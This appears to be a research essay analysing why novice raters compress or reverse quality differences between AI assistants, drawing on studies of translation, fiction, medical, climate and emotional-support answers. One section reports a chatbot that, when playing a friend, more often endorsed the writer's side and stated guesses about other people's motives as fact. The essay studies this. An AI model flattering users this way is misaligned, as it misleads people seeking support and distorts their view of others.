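Experts' judgments are imperfect, then, but why should novices' be worse? The psychologist David Dunning has an argument that applies to judgments of oneself and of other people alike. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, calls it the problem of the "flawed evaluator". Together with the fuller account in Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, it runs roughly as follows:

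1. Everyone's knowledge has gaps and errors, and people are unaware of many of their own.
2. In many fields, judging whether an answer is right takes the same knowledge as producing a right answer.
3. So people who lack the knowledge to answer correctly also can't reliably tell whether someone else has.
4. They go by what seems reasonable to them, and that may rest on a mistaken belief.

Dunning concludes that people with flawed knowledge overlook others' errors and fail to recognize better answers. Dunning adds that pooling opinions can mislead when too few people recognize the best idea.

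The gaps described in premise 1 can be very uneven. Dunning cites a study in which first-year nursing students watched videos of themselves dressing a wound. They caught 92% of the glove errors their instructors saw, but only 15% of the swab errors. A single figure for these students' expertise would hide the difference. People with no relevant knowledge at all, however, usually know they lack it. Very few would volunteer to perform a triple bypass, for example. People need some basis for thinking they understand a subject before they become overconfident, and a chatbot's fluent explanation may supply it.

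Premise 2 is the weakest premise when taken as a general claim. It is plausible for grammar, where writing a correct sentence and recognizing one draw on the same rules. But a diner can judge a meal they couldn't cook, and someone who can't code can see that a program has crashed. Dunning claims only that the premise holds in many fields.

The law professors offer a test of this because they both wrote answers and judged them. Their answers won between 3% and 51% of comparisons with the AI systems, depending on the professor. If writing and judging took the same skill, the best writers should have been the most sensitive judges. Salinas and colleagues found no such trend. Professors at every level of writing skill were more likely to choose a colleague's answer when other judges rated it highly. A defender of Dunning might reply that this is weak evidence, because the professors aimed to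 write each answer within three minutes and without research, so a poor answer may reflect haste.

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested premise 3 directly. They gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter each graded five other students' tests. The grades they gave correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. Over the five tests, the weak students' grading was off by a total of 17.4 questions, compared with 9.2 for the strong students.

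The students who knew less grammar were worse at recognizing it in others, as Dunning's argument predicts. But the difference was barely significant, and a lower correlation could come from noisier grading or from compression. To tell which, we would need to check whether these students also gave the best and worst tests more similar scores.

### What the statistical criticism leaves standing

Dunning's argument is better known as applied to judging oneself. According to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the people who do worst on a test overestimate their performance the most. In Kruger and Dunning's study of logical reasoning, the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd. The top quarter scored at the 86th and estimated the 68th.

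Much of this pattern can arise without any difference in self-insight. If everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, overestimates by 52.5 points, and the top quarter underestimates by 22.5. This combines regression to the mean with a general belief that one is above average. Ed Nuhfer and colleagues argued that random data could reproduce the effect, as the blog post *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021) recounts.

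Percentiles also make the error look larger, as a critic notes in Scientific American. In raw scores, the bottom quarter on the logic test thought they had 14.2 of 20 questions right, when they had 9.6. The limits of the scale also add to the error, because someone with no correct answers can err only by overestimating. Magnus and Peresetsky built these limits into a statistical model and report that it fits their data perfectly.

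Dunning replies in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022) by citing a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades instead of by the exam whose results they were estimating. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. The most informative evidence for Dunning's side is in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), which models people who combine a prior belief about their ability with impressions of which answers they got right. Each impression is wrong with probability ε. Even if ε is the same for everyone, the prior pulls estimates toward the middle and produces much of the familiar pattern. But in two studies with about 4,000 people each, on grammar and logic, a model with a higher ε for low scorers explained the results better.

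Other work challenges the dual-burden account, the idea that one lack of skill causes both the errors and the failure to notice them. *Skill and self-knowledge*, an experiment on matrix reasoning, is subtitled "empirical refutation of the dual-burden account". Gignac and Zajenkowski found that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of intelligence, but *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes that finding to how they recoded the answers. Whether low performers have unusually poor self-insight is still in dispute.

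The regression argument doesn't apply to the peer-grading result, which compares the grades students gave with the scores of the people they graded, not with their own scores. Some students will have landed in the bottom or top quarter by luck, but that would make the two groups' grading more alike. Refuting the dual-burden account would be more damaging, since it would count against premise 2. Compression doesn't depend on the disputed claim about self-insight. A novice who knows they can't judge a tax answer may still give a right one and a wrong one the same score.

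The ε in Jansen and colleagues' model can also describe someone judging an assistant's answers. If the rater mistakes right for wrong, or wrong for right, with probability ε, then an assistant that is right with probability p will seem right with probability

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

When ε is 0.3, an assistant that is right 90% of the time seems right 66% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time seems right 54% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 12.

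### Search, experience and credence qualities

The size of ε depends on what the rater has to check. Economists classify the qualities of a product by when buyers can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can inspect before a purchase, from experience qualities, which they discover by using the product. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a non-expert can't check even after use. In their example, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same after the operation whether or not the organ was diseased.

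Applied to AI assistants, the division predicts when novices should give different ratings:

| Quality | Example | Prediction for novices |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The answer is in the requested language and under 200 words | They separate the assistants after reading |
| Experience | The spreadsheet formula works | They separate them after trying the answers |
| Credence | The contract clause would hold up in court | They rate them alike even after use |

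The same feature can fall into different classes for different people. A security engineer may see a vulnerability in a piece of code at a glance, while the owner of a small website could run the code for years without noticing it. The class can also change over time. An error in a tax answer moves into the experience class if the tax office finds it, because the user then learns of it.

A researcher could test the prediction by having novices rate two assistants after reading their answers and again after putting those answers to use. If the assistants differ in an experience quality, the gap between their ratings should widen. If they differ in a credence quality, the gap should stay small, while experts' ratings should show a large gap from the start. The prediction also implies that compression could get worse as assistants improve. Once nearly all assistants follow instructions and write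 working formulas, the remaining differences may mostly be ones that novices can't check.

### Blind wine tasting

Wine fits this scheme awkwardly. Taste is an experience quality, so anyone who drinks two wines should be able to say which is better. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analyzed 6,175 ratings from 17 double-blind tastings, in which 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Tasters rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great, coded 1 to 4. About 12% of them had some training, such as a sommelier course.

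The fitted equations are

untrained: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

and they give these predictions:

| | $10 bottle | $100 bottle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tasters | 2.23 | 2.12 | −0.11 |
| Trained tasters | 2.10 | 2.30 | +0.21 |

The slope of ratings against price differs significantly between trained and untrained tasters (p = 0.015). The evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker (p = 0.095), and price and training together explain only about half a percent of the variation in ratings.

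Low sensitivity alone could flatten the untrained tasters' slope but not make it negative. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that ordinary drinkers don't like the same wines as experts. Price is also a doubtful measure of quality here, because experts help set it. The paper cites a finding that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raise the price of Bordeaux, so trained tasters may be following the taste that made the wine expensive.

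Goldstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Weil that tested whether tasters could distinguish wine from a good vintage and a bad one, and which they preferred. Tasters got three glasses, two with the same wine, and had to find the odd one out. 41% of them chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. If a share d could taste the difference and the rest guessed, then d + (1 − d)/3 = 0.41, so d is about 12%. The tasters who chose correctly were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one.

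An average rating doesn't show whether people can't taste a difference between two wines or can taste it but split evenly over which they prefer. This hardly matters for wine, since a drinker who enjoys the cheap bottle has made no mistake. Novices may be just as entitled to their own view of an assistant's tone or level of detail, but a wrong drug dose is wrong whether or not the reader likes the answer. To learn why novices' ratings are close together, researchers could borrow Weil's design and ask people first whether two answers differ in substance, and only then which they prefer.

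The wine data also don't establish whether the trained tasters acquired their preferences on their courses or whether people with unusual palates are more likely to sign up. Studies that compare expert and novice raters of AI have the same limitation unless they assign people to training at random.

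## Novices and experts judging the same responses

The most direct way to test whether expertise changes ratings is to have novices and experts judge the same fixed responses. Because the raters don't need the answers for their own work, experts' ability to manage without help can't explain why they might score two responses alike.

### Earlier tests with translations and stories

Researchers made such comparisons before chatbots came into wide use, though the systems they tested are long out of date. After Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had professional translators and non-experts rank human and machine translations of the same texts. The professionals agreed with each other more often and distinguished more clearly between the human and machine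 translations.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators judge the output of leading systems from an annual competition. The translators clearly preferred human translations, and they ranked the systems quite differently than the competition's crowdworkers had. But the translators also used a different method, marking individual errors while seeing the whole document, so expertise may explain only part of the difference.

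Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared crowdworkers' and English teachers' ratings of stories written by people and by a language model. The teachers rated the two kinds of story differently, but the crowdworkers did not, even when the researchers applied strict entry requirements.

### What crowdworkers missed in emotional support

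In the most detailed recent comparison, by Chi and colleagues, crowdworkers found three versions of a chatbot about equally helpful. The researchers had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once without a role, once as the writer's close friend, and once as the writer's licensed therapist.

They measured three kinds of behavior in the replies. Soothing comforts the writer, reframing offers another way of looking at what happened, and endorsing agrees with the writer's account of why it happened or who was to blame. Endorsing is easy to confuse with sympathy, but a reply can tell someone that feeling hurt makes sense without declaring that a friend meant to hurt them. The scoring guide's example of endorsing is "They clearly don't respect you", which states a guess about other people's motives as fact.

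Two language models scored the replies. Compared with having no role, playing either a friend or a therapist made the chatbot more soothing. The friend role also made it endorse more and reframe less, while the therapist role had the opposite effect. As a friend, the chatbot presented guesses about motives or outcomes as fact 13 percentage points more often than it did as a therapist, and took the writer's side on moral questions 7 points more often.

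Each of the 94 crowdworkers read one post and its three replies in random order, without knowing the role behind each reply or that a model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average helpfulness scores were 2.73 for the reply without a role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the friend and the therapist as equivalent if their scores were within half a point of each other. The estimated difference was 0.10, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, which is well within that margin.

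The crowdworkers did see that the replies differed. When they were asked which role had written each one, they were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, mostly because they recognized the therapist's replies.

To find out what they had overlooked, the researchers had two annotators from a professional counseling program code 60 of the replies for nine behaviors, three each for soothing, reframing and endorsing. The crowdworkers used a simplified version of the experts' guide, and about three of them rated each reply. Both experts found a form of endorsement in 30 instances. Most of the crowdworkers rating the reply also found it in 18 of these, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%).

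| Behavior | Crowdworkers reported it when both experts did | Crowdworkers reported it when the experts agreed it was absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

Chi and colleagues describe endorsement as a blind spot, but the false reports in the third column complicate this. The crowdworkers found endorsement least often when it was there, and they also reported it least often when it wasn't. Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating perception from caution, combines the two rates:

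d′ = z(share reported when present) − z(share reported when absent)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A rater who can't tell whether a behavior is present has a d′ of 0. The crowdworkers' d′ is 1.31 for soothing, 1.28 for reframing and 1.33 for endorsing. On these figures, they could recognize endorsing about as well as the other two behaviors but needed stronger evidence before they reported it.

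Endorsement may still be harder to judge, since individual crowdworkers agreed with each other much less about it (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about soothing (0.29) or reframing (0.27).

A d′ of 1.3 is not especially good either. If the rates for endorsement in the table applied to every reply, the crowdworkers' reports would show only 46% of any true difference in how often two chatbots endorse. The 13-point difference between the friend and the therapist would shrink to about 6 points, even before anyone judged whether endorsement made a reply less helpful.

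The comparison relies on only two experts, who agreed modestly about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 and a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Their kappas for soothing and reframing were 0.80 and 0.69. Counting only the instances on which both experts agreed probably makes the test easier for the crowdworkers, because it leaves out the doubtful ones. The crowdworkers' average score for endorsement agreed with the experts' average at 0.41, about as well as one expert agreed with the other. This makes the crowdworkers look somewhat better than they are, because averages are less noisy than individual scores.

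The experts also gave no helpfulness scores, so the crowdworkers' gap can't be compared with an expert gap. The crowdworkers may even have been right that the three versions were equally helpful. As Chi and colleagues point out, agreement can be appropriate when someone really was treated unfairly, and the study didn't measure how the replies affected anyone. The study shows that crowdworkers overlook a good deal of endorsement and that their helpfulness scores barely reflect it, but it doesn't show why. Some raters may have noticed the endorsement and liked it. A researcher could test this by checking whether people who noticed the endorsement in a reply gave that reply a lower helpfulness score than people who missed it.

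### What novices look for

Novices may overlook errors in content partly because they are checking for something else. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people to write rules that a chatbot's answer should follow. The lay people had all received help from a nutrition professional or a tutor. Everyone first wrote rules based only on the request, then revised or added to them after reading three answers.

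For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar, while a lay participant wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 rules about diet safety before reading the answers and 2.0 afterwards. The lay participants wrote none at either point. In the mathematics group, the lay participants wrote no rules about whether the concepts were correct.

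Lay participants asked for clear headings, bullet points and plain language from the start. The experts wrote rules about visual formatting only after seeing the answers, when the dietitians added an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. Well-presented answers may draw experts' attention away from content too, which is a good reason to collect their criteria before they read the answers.

This evidence consists of rules rather than ratings, and it comes from very few people. A participant who wrote no rule about accuracy may have taken it for granted. Lay participants wrote rules about allergens and health conditions, so they weren't indifferent to content.

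The medical ratings by Shekar and colleagues also suggest that novices respond to presentation more than accuracy. The 96 participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, and 87% of the inaccurate ones. On a 5-point scale, they rated the accurate answers 4.03 for completeness and the inaccurate ones 3.77, and their willingness to follow the advice 4.00 and 3.85. The difference was larger between AI answers and answers by doctors on a telemedicine site when participants rated how well they understood them, with both groups of AI answers scoring about 4.5 and the doctors' answers 3.97. Participants also trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers.

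Six physicians who didn't know who wrote each answer found no significant difference between the AI's and the doctors' answers in accuracy, strength or completeness. The lay participants may therefore have preferred the AI's answers more because they were written more clearly than because their medical content was better.

It is harder to say how much the lay ratings understate the difference between accurate and inaccurate answers. Each of the four physicians who sorted the AI answers gave an answer 3 points for "yes" (accurate), 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". Answers totaling 10 or more went into the accurate group, and the rest went into the inaccurate group. One physician changing a "yes" to a "maybe" could therefore move an answer from one group to the other. Lay people who gave the same rating to answers that totaled 9 and 10 were overlooking only a small difference. To measure compression,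 the researchers would need physicians to rate the same answers on the scale the lay participants used.

Experts' ratings can be biased too. Three physicians who knew which answers came from AI scored them significantly below the doctors' answers on all three measures. These weren't the physicians in the blind group, so they may just have had different standards. Still, a wide gap in experts' ratings may not reflect an equally wide gap in quality, especially if the experts know or can guess the source.

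### Compressed gaps and reversed preferences

Novices can also prefer the response that experts like less, which reverses the rating gap between the two responses instead of compressing it. Both patterns appear in a large study of AI fiction.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had readers compare pairs of passages of up to 450 words. A writer trained in a master's program in creative writing wrote one passage, and an AI model wrote the other. Both imitated a famous author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Readers chose which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 experts, who had the same training as the writers and never judged their own passages, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

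The AI passages came from two kinds of models. The prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers. The fine-tuned models were versions of ChatGPT, each trained further on one author's complete works.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |
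| Quality, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |

(The paper gives most of its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. One is the inverse of the other, so the result is the square of the ordinary odds. The published ratio of 8.16 for style corresponds to odds of 2.86 to 1, or 74%. The shares for prompted AI in the table come from the same conversion.)

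The general readers reversed the experts' verdict on the quality of prompted AI writing. They were evenly split on its style, which looks like complete compression. But they preferred fine-tuned AI to human writers by a wider margin than the experts did, so being worse at telling passages apart can't fully explain their judgments.

The results are easier to interpret if we treat the prompted models as a weak assistant and the fine-tuned models as a strong one, each compared with human writers. When the model was fine-tuned rather than prompted, trained readers chose the AI passage for its style 45 percentage points more often, and general readers 30 points more often. For quality, the increases were 31 and 13 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the general readers' gap between the prompted and fine-tuned models was about 70% of the trained readers' gap for style and 41% for quality.

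Low sensitivity alone would not explain the reversal. If general readers had shared the experts' preferences, only weaker by these amounts, they would have chosen prompted AI about 35% of the time for style and 40% for quality. Reaching the observed 51% and 57% also requires a separate preference for AI writing of about 0.7 on the Bradley–Terry scale, nearly the same size for both questions. General readers may therefore have split evenly on style because they could partly tell that the prompted imitations were worse but liked something else about them enough to offset this.

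This calculation assumes that the pull is the same for both kinds of AI, and the fine-tuned models covered only 30 of the 50 authors. Some of the compression may also be noise, since general readers hardly agreed with each other (kappas of 0.08 to 0.26), while trained readers agreed more (0.41 to 0.67).

General readers may prefer AI text because of its polished style. Chakrabarty and colleagues used software to score how likely each passage was to be AI-generated. Moving from the lowest to the highest score cut trained readers' odds of preferring a passage for its quality by a factor of about 7.5 and raised general readers' odds by a factor of about 1.8.

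Another explanation, which Read offers in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, is that readers want to prefer human writing but have wrong ideas about what it looks like. The essay cites a study by Porter and Machery in which people trying to identify AI-generated poems were right only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. They could evidently tell the two kinds of poem apart to some extent, but mistook the simpler AI poems for human work. On this view, people in blind tests first decide which text sounds human and then prefer it. The general readers in the fiction study may have done the same, or they may have liked polished prose regardless of who they thought had written it. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking some readers to guess which text a person wrote and checking whether they prefer that text.

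The trained readers' low opinion of prompted AI could also be partly a bias. The features that the researchers measured, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16.4% of the link between a passage's high detection score and the readers' dislike of it. The readers may have noticed weaknesses that weren't measured, or they may have recognized AI writing and marked it down for that reason. If they marked it down for being AI writing, some of the gap between experts and general readers comes from the experts' bias.

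### How much expertise is enough

People can also know a field without knowing the exact topic of a question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared these two levels of expertise using long AI-written reports on computer science research. The study hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. In the near-expert condition, four of the five judged reports on existing questions in or near their own areas. In the deep-expert condition, all five wrote questions about topics they knew in depth, usually from their own research, and judged the resulting reports.

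The near-experts' preferences matched the scores of a language model acting as a judge in 65.0% of 60 comparisons, and the deep experts' preferences matched them in 57.3% of 75. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model can replace a general researcher but not a specialist.

The difference of about 8 percentage points is weak evidence for this. Even if all the comparisons were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to 24 points. The two conditions also used different questions. One of the report-writing systems changed too, but that probably doesn't explain the difference. The annotators had often disagreed with the judge about the dropped system, so removing it should have raised the deep experts' agreement with the judge. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show whether specialists rate good and bad reports further apart, because raters who agree with a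 language model aren't necessarily right.

Specialists also disagree among themselves. In a larger part of the same study, two annotators judging the same pair of reports agreed only 55.0% of the time. This measure is strict because it counts a tie from one and a preference from the other as disagreement. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), experts choosing between two shorter answers agreed more often. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared responses by GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 to 25 requests in their field. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

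If each dietitian had the same probability p of choosing the answer that most of them favored, 75% agreement would mean p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, so p would be about 85%. A single dietitian would then differ from the majority in about one of every seven comparisons. A study that relies on one or two experts will therefore mark some novices' choices as wrong only because an expert made an unusual choice.

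### Side-by-side display and direct questions

Comparing responses directly should restore the gap for novices who merely score cautiously, but not for those who can't see the difference. Changing the rating method can therefore help test why their ratings are close together.

Karpinska and colleagues found that crowdworkers' judgments improved when they saw a machine-written story alongside a human-written one. The researchers thought this was because the human story gave the crowdworkers a standard for calibrating their scores. That suggests their earlier scores were close together partly because of how they used the scale.

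The more recent results fit this explanation less well. Each crowdworker in the emotional-support study saw all three replies to a post and still gave them similar helpfulness scores. The general readers of AI fiction chose one passage from each pair instead of using a scale, yet they still disagreed with the trained readers about prompted AI. Cautious scoring can't explain that disagreement, so the two groups must have perceived the passages differently or wanted different things from them. But neither study tested people who saw one response at a time, so showing responses together may have helped by an amount nobody measured.

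Asking about one quality at a time helps to distinguish whether raters notice it from whether they value it. Hwang and colleagues had annotators say which report they preferred overall and also rate how fully each report covered the answer they expected. The near-experts' overall preferences matched the language model's coverage scores 25.0% of the time, while their direct ratings of coverage matched 58.3% of the time. For the deep experts, the figures were 25.3% and 60.0%. Annotators could judge coverage when asked, but it had little influence on which report they preferred. An overall helpfulness score can likewise fail to reflect a difference that the rater noticed.

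### Rater training and AI critiques

If novices lack the knowledge to notice an error, they need help, such as training beforehand or a critique of each answer, which a language model can write cheaply.

In late 2023, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues tested AI-written critiques of answers about climate change (*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, 2024). The models they evaluated are now outdated, but the experiment is still useful for what it shows about raters. All 32 raters had degrees in fields related to climate or the environment, and had completed a tutorial and passed an admission test. For each quality they rated, GPT-4 wrote a short criticism of the answer, drawing on Wikipedia passages when it criticized the content.

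The researchers wrote 30 answers, each with a deliberate flaw. The three raters had relevant degrees and some training, but without critiques a majority of them caught only 18 of the flaws (60%). With critiques, a majority caught 23 (77%). This gain is encouraging but uncertain, because the p-value would be 0.06 even if the critiques never caused raters to miss a flaw they would otherwise have caught.

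In the main study, critiques also lowered the scores of GPT-4's own answers on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Quality | Raters who had never seen critiques | Raters who had seen them in earlier work but not now | Raters with critiques in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Treatment of uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |
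| Clarity | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Freedom from language errors | 4.74 | 4.66 | 4.38 |

The scores for content fell much more than those for clarity and language, as we would expect if critiques reveal flaws that raters can't easily see for themselves. Lower scores also reduce the ceiling effect. A perfect model could have beaten GPT-4 on accuracy by at most about half a point without critiques, compared with 1.33 points with them.

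When raters saw critiques, the seven models' accuracy scores ranged from 2.81 to 3.81. Bulian and colleagues had only GPT-4's answers rated without critiques, so nobody knows whether the critiques widened the gaps between models.

The middle column suggests that much of the fall came from a lasting change in the raters. Between 51% and 77% of the drop in the four content scores was already present among raters who had seen critiques before but were not shown any this time. Bulian and colleagues suggest that these raters had learned to find problems themselves, in which case repeated exposure to critiques works as training. Raters may also have become stricter in general, since language scores fell by 0.36 points with critiques even though raters identified almost no spelling, punctuation or grammar errors in GPT-4's answers. The groups also contained different raters, which could explain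 some of the difference.

The test with deliberate flaws can't settle this, because every answer in it had a flaw. It measured how often raters found real flaws, but not how often they reported flaws that didn't exist. A critique that made raters suspicious of everything would help them find more flaws without making them better at telling good answers from bad. The raters didn't accept the critiques blindly, though, since they gave an answer a higher score when they found its critique unhelpful.

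A better test would have people rate both sound and flawed answers, with and without critiques. If critiques help people notice flaws, scores for the flawed answers should fall while scores for the sound ones stay about the same. If critiques only make people stricter, both sets of scores should fall.

A newer result suggests that some raters will simply defer to the AI. Hwang and colleagues gave annotators the language-model judge's reasons for passages where the two had disagreed about relevance. Near-experts and deep experts both insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts tended to call the disagreement a matter of opinion. AI assistance may therefore have the most influence on raters who are least able to tell when it is wrong.

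## Users rating the help they received

Someone judging replies to a stranger's question can only read them. People who use an assistant for their own work also see what came of it, such as whether the program ran or the employer wrote back. This should make bad help easier to notice. But rating how much an assistant helped takes a comparison that an outside judge doesn't have to make:

help = result with the assistant − result the user would have got without it

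Users see only how a task went with the assistant and have to guess how it would have gone without it, because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. A lawyer who drafts a contract in two hours with an assistant may have saved a day or wasted twenty minutes, and can't tell which from the finished contract.

The unassisted result drops out if one user compares two assistants on the same task:

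help from A − help from B = result with A − result with B

Most users also have only one of these results, because they finish the task with one assistant and never find out what the other would have done.

If users' guesses about how they would have done without help are wrong in no particular direction, they only add noise. But guesses biased toward the result the user has just seen would compress ratings. Suppose assistant A raises a user's score on a task from 50 to 90, and assistant B raises it from 50 to 60. A user whose guess falls halfway between their true unaided score and the result will think they would have scored 70 without A and 55 without B. They credit A with 20 points instead of 40 and B with 5 instead of 10, so the gap between the assistants shrinks from 30 points to 15. This pattern is hypothetical, but it could affect even an expert who judges the finished work perfectly.

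Researchers can measure how much an assistant helps, which users have to guess, by having people do comparable tasks with and without it. They can then check the users' ratings against the results.

### What users were told and what they produced

Morabito and colleagues varied a model's quality independently of its description. They used three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Public rankings at the time put each company's models in a bottom, middle and top tier. Before using a model, each participant read a page describing either that model or another from the same company, including its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The researchers paired each model equally often with each of its company's three descriptions, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that they were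 using GPT-5. The description overstated the model's quality for 54 of the 162 crowdworkers, understated it for 54 and was accurate for the rest.

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: reproducing a picture, writing a message to a prospective employer and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored their submissions from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task. Before and after the session, participants rated the model for usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) and for how intelligent it seemed (1 to 7).

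Before using the assistant, people who had read the description that oversold it rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 on average, compared with 3.96 among those who had read the one that undersold it. The average ratings for intelligence were 5.46 and 4.79. After using it, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them, but part of the gap remained.

This result is surprising because the oversold group had worse models. The design had no way to oversell a top-tier model, so two thirds of that group used a bottom-tier model and the rest used a middle-tier one. In the undersold group, two thirds used a top-tier model. If final impressions had depended only on the model, the undersold group should have given higher ratings.

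Each step up in model tier raised the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006), while the description had no significant effect (β = 0.14, p = 0.28). The description did change how people worked. On the acronyms, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording, but this made no measurable difference to the scores.

Morabito and colleagues then looked for what predicted the change in each person's impressions. The coefficients are standardized, so they can be read as correlations:

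| | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the submitted work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

All the figures are significant (p < 0.001) except the two in the first row. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users rate their experience against their expectations, and that preference data measure how those expectations are managed at least as much as the model itself.

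The second and third rows are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they relate two opinions of the same session from the same person. The confidence questions even mention the chatbot, as in the one about whether people had succeeded at the task "using the chatbot". Someone who enjoyed the session may well answer all of these questions generously.

The first row has a different problem, which is that its numbers would be small even if users had noticed which models were better. The published coefficients imply that model tier and the quality of the work correlated at only about 0.28, since quality also depended on the person and on luck. Suppose users' impressions correlated with model tier at 0.4 and had no other connection to the quality of the work. Their correlation with quality would then be 0.4 × 0.28, or 0.11, which matches the figure for perceived intelligence. The 95%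 confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.04 to 0.26.

A more direct test would compare the final ratings of people who used bottom-, middle- and top-tier models. This would be a fair comparison because each tier came with the same mix of descriptions. The paper doesn't report it, so we don't know how much the models themselves affected the ratings, only that the descriptions did.

The quality scores are also noisy. Three people rated a sample of the submissions, and their scores correlated with each other at only about 0.30. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average of the three at 0.30. A fourth human rater of the same standard would have reached about 0.41, because an average of three people is less noisy than one person, but Morabito and colleagues treat the two 0.30 figures as equally good. GPT-5 did better than such a rater on the pictures and worse on the messages and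 acronyms, the two tasks where the model's tier made a significant difference. Random errors in GPT-5's scores would hide a link between quality and impressions but wouldn't create a difference between tiers, although a preference for the style of newer models could.

The study didn't measure anyone's knowledge of the tasks, and it's hard to say who would count as an expert in funny acronyms. It is therefore evidence about users in general, not novices in particular. Neither experience nor comfort with chatbots significantly changed the effect of the description. All four estimates for the change in impressions point toward larger corrections by people with more experience, but the estimates come from the same people and overlap heavily, and all their confidence intervals include zero.

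### Building a house with the plan in view

Users can give assistants very different ratings under the right conditions. In the human study in *AssistanceZero*, 16 people each built the same Minecraft house five times. The first build was solo practice. The other four came in random order: one alone, one with each of two AI assistants, and one with an experienced human player. The researchers had trained the weaker AI to imitate players. The better one planned its moves while tracking its uncertainty about what the user wanted, an approach called an assistance game. Participants didn't know which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed.

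| Assistant | Average helpfulness, 1 to 5 (90% confidence interval) | Building actions by a simulated player, who needed 245 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating AI | 1.7 (±0.3) | 241 |
| Planning AI | 3.1 (±0.4) | 179 |
| Human expert | 4.0 (±0.5) | not tested |

The last column comes from a separate test with a computer model of a player. The results with real players agreed with that test. The players needed significantly fewer actions with the planning AI than alone, and they commented that the imitating AI was no help at all. Their ratings ranked the assistants correctly and were widely spread rather than compressed.

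The task made the help easy to judge. Participants could display the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the building site, while the assistant had to infer the plan from what they did. A misplaced block was therefore obvious, and someone had to use an action to remove it. The correctness of a block was a search quality, which anyone could inspect on the spot. Even a complete beginner could use the blueprint to tell good help from bad, whereas a client asking about a tax deduction has no such reference.

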